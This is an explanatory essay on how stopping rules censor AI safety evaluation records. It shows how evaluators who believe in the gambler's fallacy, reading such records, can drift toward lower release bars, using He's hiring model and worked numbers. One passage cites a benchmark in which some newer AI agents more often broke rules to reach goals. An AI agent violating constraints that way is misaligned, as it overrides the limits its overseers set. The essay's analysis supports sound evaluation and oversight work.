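# Stopping rules in AI safety evaluations and what later evaluators learn from the record

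## What a record leaves out when testing stops after a good result

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone make a weapon, or tends to behave in ways its developer does not want. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside specialists run others. Testing is expensive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) estimates that a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 items per task and five repetitions per item, takes a million calls to a single model. At some point, someone has to decide to stop testing.

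An evaluation is sequential when results arrive one at a time and the decision to continue can depend on the results so far. Each result is called a draw. A draw may be the result of one test run, the score of one candidate build (a trained version that the developer might release) or the score of one model version in a series. Higher means safer unless noted otherwise. The stopping rule determines, after each draw, whether testing continues, and it can be a written procedure or a team's habit. The bar is the lowest result at which the evaluator stops and accepts.

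*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists several stopping rules for evaluators of AI models. One ends testing once the model's performance is confidently above or below a set threshold. Another ends it when more samples would add too little precision to be worthwhile. Pilditch's software follows a rule of the second kind. It ends testing when the range that probably contains the true score is narrow enough, whether the score is good or bad. In nine trial evaluations, this rule would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs and changed the final scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

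Pilditch also says the main danger of stopping early is that testing may end before a rare but important event has occurred. When a model succeeds at a task less than 1 per cent of the time, the software therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is, so testing runs longer. On a test of a dangerous ability, a success rate that low is reassuring, so this rule extends testing when the result looks good.

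People who are searching for something acceptable tend to carry on after a bad result and stop after a good one. The European Union's arrangements for the most capable AI models partly follow this pattern. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it assesses a model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds protections and assesses the model again from the start. If they are, it may go ahead without another full round of assessment. The chapter also calls for monitoring after release and, with some exceptions, an updated report every six months on a company's most capable models.

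When testing stops after a good result, the record is censored in the statistical sense, meaning that it lacks the results further testing would have produced. Those results were never obtained, so the term doesn't imply that anyone hid them.

### Who inherits the record

Other people, including later teams at the same company, then work from the record that is left. Under the European Commission's chapter, evaluation teams receive relevant past results, and the company keeps its descriptions of evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. A company may also do less testing on a new model if it can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the whole process. Anthropic made a comparison of this general kind in its *System Card* (2026), the report it published in July alongside its model Claude Opus 5. The card describes Opus 5 as no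 more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions.

Outside reviewers and regulators also inherit these records. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators. The EU's AI Office receives a report on each model that falls under the code, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documentation and run its own evaluations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires companies to disclose evidence about their risk management. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), one aim of the law is to build up evidence to inform later policy.

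Later evaluators may get the results without the stopping rule that selected them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) counts when to stop testing among the judgments that shape a model's safety profile, and objects that no one requires companies to disclose such judgments as decisions. A reviewer can then have a long, honest list of scores and still not know why testing stopped when it did.

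### A made-up record of a hundred models

Suppose a hundred models each take a safety test, and each has a 0.6 probability of passing. A model that passes takes no further test. A model that fails takes one more, again with a 0.6 probability of passing, independent of the first result. The table shows averages, and real counts would vary a little around them.

| First test | Second test | Models, if all took both tests | What the record holds |
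|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 36 | First pass only |
| Pass | Fail | 24 | First pass only |
| Fail | Pass | 24 | Both results |
| Fail | Fail | 16 | Both results |

The record therefore holds 60 single passes, 24 failures followed by a pass, and 16 double failures. With full testing, the 60 single passes would have become 36 double passes and 24 passes followed by a failure, but the record shows neither of these outcomes. A streak is a run of two or more results on the same side of the average, so this record has 16 bad streaks and no good ones.

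The gap does no harm by itself. A reader who knows that the results are independent can divide the 24 second-test passes by the 40 second tests and get the correct pass rate, 0.60.

A reader of the same record might commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that independent results tend to reverse, so that a fair coin is "due" to land on heads after three tails in a row. She might expect the pass rate on a second test to be 15 points higher than usual after a failure and 10 points lower after a pass. Because 40 models fail first and 60 pass first, these differences cancel out (40 × 15 = 60 × 10), so she doesn't expect second tests to be easier or harder overall.

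If the usual pass rate on second tests were 0.60, she would expect a rate of 0.75 after a failure, or 30 passes among the 40 models retested after failing. The record shows 24, a rate of 0.60. Because she does not doubt her belief in reversals, she concludes that second tests generally go worse than first tests. She subtracts the 15 points she attributes to the earlier failures from the observed 0.60 and estimates that the usual pass rate on second tests is 0.45.

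The record contains no evidence against her theory because no one ran the tests that would have contradicted it. A usual pass rate of 0.45 plus a 15-point rebound predicts exactly the 24 passes recorded. For the 60 models that never took a second test, her theory implies a pass rate of 0.35, or 21 double passes, but full testing would have produced 36.

Had every model taken both, she would have been surprised in the other direction too. Among the 60 that passed first she would have expected 30 to pass again and found 36. Correcting for the bad luck she thought was due to them, she would have put their usual rate at 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Weighted by the number of models in each group, her two errors cancel:

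0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60

So her mistaken belief about luck is the same in both cases, but it leads her to a wrong pass rate only when the good streaks are missing.

The sizes of her two errors are made up for the example, which also assumes that the tests are independent and that she sees all the failures. Suppose the evaluator had published only each model's last result. The record would then show 84 passes and 16 failures, and a reader who treated these as a random sample of results would estimate the pass rate at 0.84. This mistake is called selection neglect, which means treating a selected sample as if it were complete, and here it makes the reader too optimistic.

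AI companies publish records that favour the end of the sequence. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and that the card's results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. This is a reasonable way to describe the product customers will use, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how often a disappointing snapshot led to a better one.

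### The hiring managers, and the question for AI

The idea behind the example comes from economics. *Mislearning from censored data* (He, 2022) describes managers who each fill one job opening, with a different manager every year. A manager sees candidates one at a time and hires the first who seems good enough, so she never sees the later ones. She keeps looking only when the early candidates are below average, and because she expects bad luck to be followed by good, she then expects someone better. A good candidate therefore teaches her little about the labour pool, while another weak one surprises her and leads her to conclude that the pool is poor. On average she becomes too pessimistic about the pool, and she passes her view on to the junior managers who consult her. They settle for less, stop sooner and leave a record with even more missing from it. An earlier version of the paper (He,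 2018) also considers managers who arrive in cohorts. If the first cohort starts with correct beliefs, the average quality of the people hired falls from each cohort to the next.

The bias is well documented. He cites laboratory work in which people judged a sequence that switches sides 60 per cent of the time to be more random than one that switches half the time, as a fair coin does. He also cites evidence of the bias among professionals. In a study of business-school admissions, interviewers who had just seen applicants one standard deviation worse than usual expected the next one to beat the average by the equivalent of two years' work experience. He proves that the bias and the censoring make the managers' estimates too pessimistic only in combination, and that neither distorts the estimates alone.

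The same thing may happen to people who evaluate AI models and lower their bar, but this is a hypothesis. He's examples are hiring, selling a house and looking for work, and no study has yet shown the loop operating in AI evaluation. AI evaluation resembles these cases in that evaluators often test again after a failure, they hand their results on, and the next team has to judge what another round would bring.

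Pessimism about further attempts can do harm even in a safety team, depending on how the team sets its bar for release. Suppose a developer has a build with a middling safety score and can either release it or spend another month training a replacement. If the team has learned from the record that a second attempt succeeds 45 times in 100 rather than 60, the extra month looks less worthwhile and the middling build looks better. Pessimism lowers the bar in this case because the bar is relative, meaning that it depends on what the team expects further search to yield. The hiring managers use the same kind of bar.

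An absolute bar is fixed in advance at the level of risk that someone has judged acceptable. A team that does not expect to reach it has to delay or cancel the release instead of releasing a worse model. The European Commission's chapter points towards such a bar, since companies that sign it define measurable tiers of risk and proceed only when they find the risk acceptable. However, they write those criteria themselves and review the framework that contains them at least once a year, so the bar can still change between one model and the next.

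## How pessimism and a falling bar feed each other in the original model

Hiring managers' beliefs determine where they set their bar, and the bar determines which results the next manager sees. He's model expresses both relationships as formulas, which can be used to calculate how far the bar falls and how much is lost as a result.

### The two-draw problem

Each manager in the model sees at most two candidates. The first has quality x₁. If she hires that person she stops, and her payoff is x₁. If she goes on she pays a cost κ for the extra round of search (a negative κ stands for a subsidy) and meets a second candidate, of quality x₂. With probability q the first candidate is still available, and she hires the better of the two. Otherwise she has to take the second. Given the two qualities, going on is worth on average

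q × max(x₁, x₂) + (1 − q) × x₂ − κ

She knows κ and q but not how good the candidates are in general. Draws follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ and a mean of μ₁ for first draws and μ₂ for second draws. The two means can differ, for example because strong candidates leave the market early in the season.

The true reversal r is the average number of points by which the second draw falls below μ₂ when the first draw lands one point above μ₁. If the manager is working through a small pool, r may be positive, since a good early candidate leaves weaker ones behind. If the draws are independent, r is zero. The believed reversal γ is what the manager believes r to be. She commits the gambler's fallacy when r is zero and γ is above zero.

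He lets managers consider a range of values for γ and learn which fits best. But if the range leaves out the true value, they settle at the edge of the range nearest to it. A manager who is sure there is at least some reversal therefore keeps believing in the smallest amount she thinks possible. From here on, γ is a single fixed number.

### What the record teaches a biased reader

Suppose a large group of managers all stop searching when x₁ is at or above a bar c, and a later manager uses the record of their searches to estimate μ₁ and μ₂. The record holds a first draw for every search, but a second draw only where the first fell below c.

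No estimate will fit perfectly, because she is wrong about reversals. He assumes that she arrives at the best-fitting belief, the one that makes the record least surprising. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the misfit. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's true probability and the probability she gives it, then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its true probability. The divergence is zero for someone who has every probability right, 0.02 for someone who thinks a fair coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, and 0.51 for someone who thinks it does so 90 per cent of the time.

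For normal distributions with a known spread, this reduces to least squares, the usual method for fitting a line to a scatter of points. Each two-draw search is a point, with the first draw on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. The manager has already decided that the line slopes down by γ, so she can choose only its height.

Call her estimate of the second mean m. After a first draw of x₁ she expects the second to average m − γ(x₁ − μ₁), while the true average is μ₂ − r(x₁ − μ₁). The best height for the line is the one at which her overestimates and underestimates cancel out over all the searches that went on to a second draw. First draws in those searches average E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c], which is the standard way of writing "the mean of the first draws that fall below c". So

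m − γ(E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c] − μ₁) = μ₂ − r(E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c] − μ₁)

and moving the terms around gives

m = μ₂ + (r − γ)(μ₁ − E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c])

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, for a rule that stops after good draws. The sign of the error can change if the rule stops after bad draws, or if the reader underestimates reversal. The derivation assumes that she has μ₁ right, which she does because the record contains every first draw. Misjudging μ₁ couldn't improve her fit to the second draws either, because it would shift her line up or down, and she can do that just as well by changing m.

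The last bracket is how far rejected first draws fall below the average. When draws are independent, her estimate is therefore the truth minus the rebound she expected, which is γ times that shortfall. The reader of the hundred made-up models made the same subtraction when she took 15 points off the pass rate.

The error is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A reader with the right view of reversals (γ = r) estimates μ₂ correctly however heavy the censoring. A biased reader with a complete record also estimates it correctly, because the first draws average μ₁ and there is no shortfall to explain. The table shows the estimate of μ₂ in each case when draws are independent, both means are 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the censored record comes from managers who stopped at 0 or above.

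| Reader | Complete record | Record censored at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Believes draws are independent (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Expects reversals (γ = 0.5) | 0 | −0.40 |

### From the belief to the bar and back

The next manager acts on the estimate. This example uses the values from the table and assumes that continuing the search is free (κ = 0) and that a rejected candidate cannot be hired later (q = 0). He plots this case in the August 2019 version of the paper, and the figures below come from putting the same values into the formulas.

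A manager with correct beliefs sets her bar at 0, since the second draw is worth 0 on average. A biased manager stops when the first draw is at least as good as the second draw she expects. At her bar the two are equal, so c = m − 0.5c, and c = m/1.5. If m falls by 0.3, her bar falls by 0.2. More generally, Kevin He shows that each point of pessimism lowers the bar by 1/(1 + γ) points, whatever the cost of continuing and the chance of recall.

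When a cohort of managers uses the right bar, the first draws they reject average −0.80. A reader with γ = 0.5 expects second draws to be 0.40 better than usual after such bad luck. The second draws average 0, as independent draws would, so she concludes that the usual level must be −0.40. She divides this by 1.5 and sets her own bar at −0.27.

Her cohort now rejects only first draws below −0.27, which average −0.97. The next cohort expects a rebound of 0.49 after such poor first draws. The second draws again average 0, so the estimate drops to −0.49 and the bar to −0.32. The third cohort sets the bar at −0.34. Over successive cohorts, the bar approaches about −0.343 and the estimate approaches about −0.514.

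| Cohort | Mean rejected first draw in the record it reads | Belief about the second mean | Bar | First draws accepted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.399 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.27 | 60% | 0.385 |
| 2 | −0.97 | −0.49 | −0.32 | 63% | 0.378 |
| 3 | −1.02 | −0.51 | −0.34 | 63% | 0.377 |
| Limit | −1.03 | −0.514 | −0.343 | 63% | 0.376 |

The candidate pool stays the same from one cohort to the next, and second draws average 0 in every cohort's record. The belief grows more pessimistic because each cohort turns away a poorer group of first candidates than the one before. Its successors then expect even better luck on the second draw, so the same average of 0 disappoints them more.

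Average payoff falls from 0.399 to 0.376, a small loss of 0.023 standard deviations. A manager who always took the first candidate would average 0, so being able to search is worth 0.399, and the loop removes about 6 per cent of that. The lower bar matters only when the first draw lies between −0.343 and 0. This happens in 13 searches out of 100, and in those the manager loses 0.17 on average. Well over half of the loss comes from the first step, reading a censored record with the wrong idea about luck, and the rest comes from the feedback.

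A stronger bias lowers the payoff further. With γ = 1, managers expect a first draw one point below average to be followed by a second draw one point above average. The bar then settles near −0.61 and the payoff near 0.331, a loss of 17 per cent.

These are averages, and someone who evaluates safety may care more about the worst cases. In this example, the lower bar makes very poor hires rarer. With the right bar, 7.9 per cent of searches end with a candidate more than one standard deviation below the mean, compared with 5.8 per cent when the bar is at −0.343. This is because a manager who rejects the first candidate must take the second, however bad, and the biased managers reject the first less often. The same reasoning does not apply to a developer who can refuse both builds.

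### Where the fall stops

In the worked case the bar drops by 0.27, then by 0.06, then by 0.01. He's Proposition 2 gives a condition under which there is exactly one steady state, a belief and a bar that reproduce each other:

|(r − γ)/(1 + γ)| < 1

The fraction comes from following a change once around the loop. Lowering the belief by one point lowers the bar by 1/(1 + γ) points. Lowering the bar by one point lowers the mean of the rejected draws by at most one point, which moves the next belief by at most |r − γ| points. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original change by at most |r − γ|/(1 + γ). If this fraction is below one, each change in belief is smaller than the last.

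For independent draws, the fraction is γ/(1 + γ) in size, which is below one however strong the fallacy is. With γ = 0.5 it is a third, so each drop is at most a third of the one before. The gambler's fallacy alone can therefore lower the bar a long way, but not for ever. Other mistakes can make it fall without end. In one example with no steady state, the managers believe results are independent when they really persist very strongly (r = −2), and from a bar of 0 the next bars would be −1.6, −4.0 and −8.5.

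Proposition 3 compares the steady state with the best possible rule. If the condition holds, managers who exaggerate reversals end up with a bar below the right one. (This assumes that r and γ are both above −1, so that stopping after good draws makes sense in the first place.)

The fallacy can also make a manager too choosy, so the result is less obvious than it looks. Suppose first draws average 1 and second draws average 0, with everything else as before. The right bar is still 0. But a biased manager who knows both means will reject a first candidate of quality 0.2, because that is well below the early average and she thinks good luck is due. Her bar is 0.33, which is too high, so she stops too late.

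This doesn't last once her successors learn from censored records. If each cohort reads the previous cohort's record, the next bar is −0.09, already below the right one, and later bars settle near −0.24.

In the steady state, a manager holds the belief that best fits what she sees, so her forecasts of the second draw are right on average over all the first draws she would reject. But she forecasts a higher second draw after a worse first draw, so her forecasts are too high after the worst rejected draws and too low after the best. In the original worked case, both means are 0, so the true average of the second draw is 0 whatever the first draw was. She expects 0.49 after a first draw of −2, 0 after one of −1.03, and −0.34 after one right at the bar. Whether she stops depends on her forecast at the bar, where the decision is close and her forecast is the lowest she makes for any draw she might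 reject.

### Who reads which records

The worked sequence assumes that each cohort reads only the record of the cohort before it. The 2019 version uses this case as a step in a proof and plots it for comparison. Its two main settings differ from this case and correspond to two ways an organisation might pass on what it knows.

In the large-generations setting, managers arrive in big cohorts and everyone reads the complete records of all earlier cohorts. Older cohorts had higher bars, so they went on to a second draw more often. Their records hold the decline back because fewer second draws are missing, and they carry more weight than newer records because they contain more second draws. With cohorts of equal size and the values used above, the two ways of reading compare as follows.

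| Cohort | Bar if it reads only the previous cohort | Bar if it reads all earlier cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| 3 | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Long run | −0.343 | −0.343 |

Keeping the old records slows the decline, but both columns end at the same values. In the long run, almost all the records come from cohorts whose bars were already close to the final one, so the few good early records stop making a difference. He proves in general that the endpoint is the same, and also that beliefs and bars in this setting move in only one direction from each cohort to the next. This is why average payoff falls every time when the first cohort starts from the right bar.

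In the one-by-one setting, a single manager each year inherits a belief from her predecessor, runs one search, updates the belief by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence) and hands it on. Even if she never sees a record of the earlier searches, she isn't protected from her predecessors' mistake, because the belief she inherits already contains everything those searches taught them. He notes that the beliefs would develop in the same way if every manager began with the same opinion as the first and read all the earlier searches.

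One search is weak evidence, so beliefs and bars in this setting fluctuate with luck, and a run of good second candidates can raise the bar for a while. The steady decline seen with large cohorts therefore doesn't predict year-to-year changes here. In Proposition 7, He proves that the bar and the belief still eventually reach the same steady state with probability one, provided that the condition of Proposition 2 holds and the first manager has not ruled out the steady-state values from the start.

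Each manager's bar depends on the luck of those before her, and the bar determines whether her search produces a second draw. The second draws therefore aren't an ordinary random sample, and the usual law of large numbers doesn't apply. The proof instead uses a version of the law that allows this kind of dependence, then bounds the steady state from above and below. If bars eventually stay within some range, the formula for m confines beliefs to a range too. Those beliefs confine the bars to a narrower range, and repeating the argument shrinks the range to a single point.

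The theorem describes the very long run but doesn't establish how quickly a firm approaches the steady state. A firm that fills one post a year could spend decades some way above or below it. This matters when applying the result to a field where a record may cover only a handful of models.

### What softens the pessimism, and what leaves it in place

So far the managers have known how widely candidates vary. Proposition 5 covers managers who have to estimate the variance (the square of the standard deviation) as well as the means. They get the same wrong answer for μ₂ and also overestimate the variance of the second draws, by γ² times the variance of the rejected first draws. Even after lowering her estimate of the mean, a biased reader sees more streaks than she expected, and she attributes them to noise. In the worked case, she estimates a variance of 1.09 from a record censored at 0,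 when the true variance is 1. In the 2019 version's hiring interpretation, managers come to believe that late applicants happen to suit some vacancies and not others, although all the vacancies are alike.

This second mistake partly offsets the first if there is some chance of going back to the first candidate. A manager who can go back gains from a very good second draw and has some protection against a very bad one, so more noise makes continuing look more attractive. By Proposition 6, when q is strictly between 0 and 1, managers who estimate the variance are less pessimistic about the mean and set a higher bar than managers who know the variance.

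The benefit can be tiny. In the worked case with q = 0.5, the right bar is 0.28, but managers who know the variance settle at about −0.10 and those who have to estimate it settle at about −0.09. With q = 0 there is no benefit, because a manager who can't go back cares only about the average second draw, so the limit of −0.343 stands. As the bar falls and the censoring gets worse, the compensating exaggeration also shrinks, because the rejected first draws lie closer together.

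Knowing that the two draws come from the same source helps much more. The managers above estimate the two means separately, which is how they can be right about early candidates and wrong about late ones. He also considers managers who are certain that the means are equal and so estimate a single number. The complete set of first draws then keeps pulling their estimate back towards the truth. After a record censored at 0, their estimate is −0.14 instead of −0.40. If each cohort reads the previous one's record, the bar settles near −0.15 and the payoff near 0.395, a loss of about 1 per cent. Two runs of the same test on the same build of an AI model would fit this case, but two successive builds might not, since the second may really be better or worse than the first.

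The pessimism persists under several other changes to the model. The 2019 version extends the result to searches with more than two draws, and to other symmetric distributions with a single peak, such as the logistic. Readers don't have to be sophisticated, since someone who just picks the means that reproduce the averages in the record arrives at the same formula in the normal case. The record doesn't have to be enormous either, since He finds that one of just 100 searches is very likely to make a biased reader too pessimistic. If some of the managers are free of the bias, the pessimism may be milder, but it doesn't disappear.

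In the pass-or-fail example of the hundred models, even a very large record couldn't cure the bias itself, because every retested model had failed first. A record of scores is more informative. If luck reversed, second draws would be better after a terrible first draw than after a mildly disappointing one, and in a large record the reader could see that they aren't.

In He's explanation, she may never notice her mistake because she has no reason to look for it. Given what she believes about reversals, she needs only two averages to choose her bar. The first is the mean of all first draws. The second is the mean, across searches with both draws, of the second draw plus γ times the first. In the record censored at 0, these averages are 0 and −0.40. Her theory fits both exactly if first draws average 0 and second draws average −0.40. To find the mistake, she would have to plot the second draws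 against the first and see a flat cloud of points where she expected a downward slope.

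## Checking whether the conditions for the loop hold

The hiring managers end up too pessimistic because they stop after good candidates, expect more reversal than there is and set their bar by what further search would bring. Someone who inherits a record of AI safety tests may face a different combination of these conditions. The pessimism may then shrink, disappear or turn into optimism, so it is worth checking each condition before applying the model's conclusions.

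Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below use He's formulas with the values from the earlier worked case: means of 0, a standard deviation of 1, free search and no going back to the first draw.

### Which results end testing

A reader's error depends on which first draws were followed by a second. If evaluators stop testing after good results, the first draws that were followed by a second are worse than average, so a reader who expects reversals predicts a good second result. If evaluators stop after bad results, those first draws are better than average, and the same reader predicts a bad second result. A reader who expects results to persist makes the opposite prediction in each case.

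The table shows the resulting error in the estimate of the average second draw, for independent draws and a stopping point of 0.

| Testing stops after | Reader expects reversal (γ = 0.5) | Reader expects persistence (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Good results | −0.40, too pessimistic | +0.40, too optimistic |
| Bad results | +0.40, too optimistic | −0.40, too pessimistic |

If the draws are not independent, the signs are the same, but the columns depend on whether γ is above or below the true reversal r.

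Stopping after a bad result is natural for a team that wants a single demonstration that a model is dangerous. Suppose such a team tested the hundred made-up models, each with a 0.6 probability of passing, and stopped testing each one at its first failure. Only the 60 models that passed the first test would take a second. As in the earlier example, a reader who expects reversals and works from those 60 alone would put the usual pass rate at 0.70 instead of 0.60. This is the more dangerous mistake for a safety reviewer, because it makes the models look safer than they are.

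The bottom row of the table describes how a reader misreads a record, but it doesn't predict what happens to the bar. Proposition 1 takes the stopping rule as given, whatever the reason for it. The loop also requires that people stop when they think stopping is better than continuing. He shows that, for someone searching for a high draw, stopping after bad results is better only if γ is below −1. Such a person expects a first draw one point worse than usual to precede a second that is more than one point worse than usual. The team looking for a demonstration has a different reason to stop, since one failure answers its question.

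Some safety scores measure harm, so a lower number is better. He works through a version of this, in which a person can do a task today at a known cost or leave it until tomorrow at an unknown one. People stop when today's cost is low, and readers who expect reversals overestimate tomorrow's cost, which is again pessimism. A record of harm rates in which testing ends at a low rate therefore belongs in the top row, and a reviewer should reverse the scale before using the table.

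Other rules end testing after either a high or a low result, for example when it is clearly above or clearly below a threshold. The proof of Proposition 1 also covers these rules, because the error depends only on the average of the first draws that led to a second. If testing continues after results between −1 and 1, that average is 0 and a biased reader makes no error. If it continues after results between −1.5 and 0.5, the average is −0.36 and a reader with γ = 0.5 is too pessimistic by 0.18. The same reader would be too pessimistic by 0.25 if the evaluators stopped only after results above 0.5.

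### How one result bears on the next

Unlike the draws in the worked case, successive builds of an AI model may not be independent, because they often share training data and a base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt into more specialised versions. Suppose half of the variance in safety scores comes from what two builds share, and the other half from luck that is new each time. If the first build scores one point above average, the shared part accounts for half a point of that on average, so the second build also tends to score half a point above average, which is r = −0.5 in the model's terms.

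A reader who assumes that the builds are independent can misread such a record even if she doesn't believe in the gambler's fallacy. When the record is censored at 0, the second builds average −0.40 because they share the weaknesses of the failed first builds. She takes them for a fair sample and concludes that second builds are generally that poor. Second builds after good first ones would have been better than average, but no one made them.

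She then sets her bar at −0.40, and her successors set theirs at −0.53, −0.58 and −0.60, until the bar settles near −0.61. The right bar is still 0, since a first build at −0.2 would on average be followed by one at −0.1. The final bar is the same as for managers with independent draws and a very strong gambler's fallacy (γ = 1), and the loss is again 17 per cent of the value of being able to search. Stronger persistence has a much larger effect. With r = −0.9, the bar settles near −2.7, and evaluators accept 997 first builds out of 1,000.

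Readers who overrate persistence make the opposite mistake. Suppose draws are independent but readers believe γ = −0.25. They expect a bad first draw to be followed by another bad one. When second draws turn out better than that, they conclude that second draws are generally good. Starting from 0, the bar rises to 0.27. The higher bar leaves fewer second draws missing, so the next readers are misled less and set the bar at 0.21. It settles near 0.22. He calls this a negative feedback loop, because here a change in the bar moves the next belief in the opposite direction.

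Some evidence suggests that safety carries over from one stage of a model's training to the next. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that trained AI agents first to be safe and then to be helpful. The experiments measured how much of the safety gain remained, on a scale from 0 (the second stage erased the gain) to 1 (the second stage had no effect). The second stage changed the models much less than the first. A new build made by training an old one further may therefore inherit much of the old one's safety.

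Models may inherit harmful traits in the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of systems that help improve themselves, discusses unsafe changes that persist from one model to its successors. A build can also inherit from several models if developers merge them, or from an earlier version if it learns from material that version produced.

Even models that do not descend from one another can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one dataset and 60 per cent in another, at least about double the baseline rate. Agreement was higher when models came from the same developer, shared an architecture or were similar in size. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent of their shared errors.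 These results make independence a poor default assumption, but they can't be converted into a value of r for overall safety scores because they measure errors on individual questions.

Persistence from older to newer models is far from complete, though. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal. It compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to attribute to sampling error.

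Regression to the mean can produce ups and downs like these. Even when draws are independent, an unusually safe model will probably be followed by a less safe one, because most models are less safe than it is. In a true reversal, the successors of unusually safe models would be less safe than the average model, not just less safe than their predecessors.

Short records can also suggest reversals that aren't there. Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) prove in *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* that a standard measure of how results depend on earlier streaks is biased, and that the bias generally shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Suppose that many models each take three independent tests, with a 0.5 probability of passing each one. For each model that passed at least one of its first two tests, a reviewer works out how often a pass was followed by another pass. The average of these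 shares is 5/12, or 0.42, which makes it look as if passing makes the next pass less likely. If the reviewer instead pools all the tests that followed a pass, the pass rate is 0.50, which matches the true probability.

Estimating r well takes a lot of data. If scores are censored at 0, the record must include about 44 cases in which a failed first build led to a second before a value of −0.5 lies two standard errors from zero. A published record of a few models is too small for that. A reviewer can still ask how the developer made the second build, and should expect more persistence if the developer trained the first build further than if it started afresh.

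### Whether the results measure the same thing

A reader makes a smaller error if they know that the first and second draws have the same average, as with two runs of the same test on the same build. Proposition 11 of the 2019 paper gives the size of this error.

Call the true common mean μ and her estimate m. Let P be the share of first draws below the bar c. She expects first draws to average m and, after a first draw of x₁, expects the second to average m − γ(x₁ − m). The best-fitting m makes the following sum as small as possible, where the average is over first draws below c:

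(m − μ)² + P × average of [m − γ(x₁ − m) − μ]²

The first term is her error on first draws, and the second is her error on the second draws that she sees. At the lowest point of the sum, a small change in m makes no difference, so

(m − μ) + P(1 + γ) × [(1 + γ)m − γE[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c] − μ] = 0

Solving for m gives

m = μ − Pγ(1 + γ)(μ − E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ c]) / [1 + P(1 + γ)²]

If the record is censored at 0 and γ = 0.5, P is 0.5 and the rejected first draws fall 0.80 below the mean on average. The numerator is 0.30 and the denominator is 2.125, so her estimate is −0.14, compared with −0.40 when the means are separate.

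Part of the improvement comes from the first draws, which on their own would give her the correct answer of 0. The rest comes from her expecting less of a rebound in the second draws, because the rejected first draws look less unlucky once she lowers her estimate of the common mean. On their own, the second draws would then lead her to −0.27 rather than −0.40. The formula weights the second draws at 53 per cent and the first draws at 47 per cent.

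As the bar falls, the two readers' errors diverge.

| Bar that censored the record | Error with separate means | Error with a common mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| −1 | −0.76 | −0.13 |
| −2 | −1.19 | −0.04 |

The error grows without limit when the means are separate. With a common mean and γ = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.16, because a low bar leaves few second draws in the record.

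A reviewer shouldn't assume a common mean just to get this protection. Developers usually change something after a failed test, and the change may work. Suppose second builds are better than first ones by 0.5. A biased reader who estimates the means separately puts the second mean at 0.10, which is 0.40 too low. If she assumes the means are equal, her estimate is 0.04, which is 0.46 too low. Under the same assumption, even a reader who correctly believes that draws are independent would put the second mean at 0.17 instead of 0.5, because the poorer first builds lower her estimate.

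Both the model and the test can change between draws. If a developer adds harder questions after a failure, a poor second score may be due to those questions, and neither the common mean nor the reader's idea of luck will explain it. The comparison of nine product families avoids this problem by using the same scenarios for both models in each pair.

### Whether the bar depends on further search

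Pessimism about further search lowers the bar for release only when that bar is relative to the build the team expects to get next. Suppose a team has read a record censored at 0 and believes that second builds average −0.40, with γ = 0.5. Its first build scores −0.2. After that mild disappointment, the team expects a replacement to average −0.30, so it releases the build it has, even though a replacement would actually average 0.

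Now suppose the team has an absolute bar of 0. It can't release the build, whatever it thinks of the alternatives. It estimates that a replacement has a 38 per cent chance of reaching the bar, when the real chance is 50 per cent. It may therefore plan for more rounds of work and testing, or abandon a model that it could have made safe.

An absolute bar also stops the pessimism from growing from one reader to the next. Each team leaves a record censored at 0, so every new reader with the same bias arrives at the same wrong estimate of −0.40.

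A reviewer can find out whether a team's bar is fixed or relative by asking what the team would do if it learned that no better build was coming. If the team would release the current build after all, the bar is relative, even if the policy states a fixed number.

Many bars may lie in between. A company might set a fixed limit but revise it partly according to what its teams think they can achieve. Suppose the new bar is a weighted average of 0 and the bar a pessimistic team would choose. The bar settles near −0.07 if the team's choice has a weight of one quarter, near −0.15 with a weight of one half, and near −0.34 with full weight, as in the original loop.

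AI developers differ from hiring managers in another way that seems to protect them. A rejected candidate may take another job, but a developer can save the first build and release it if the second is worse. He's model assumes some chance of losing the first draw. If the first draw can't be lost and another round requires no resources, a team always tries again, so nothing is missing from the record.

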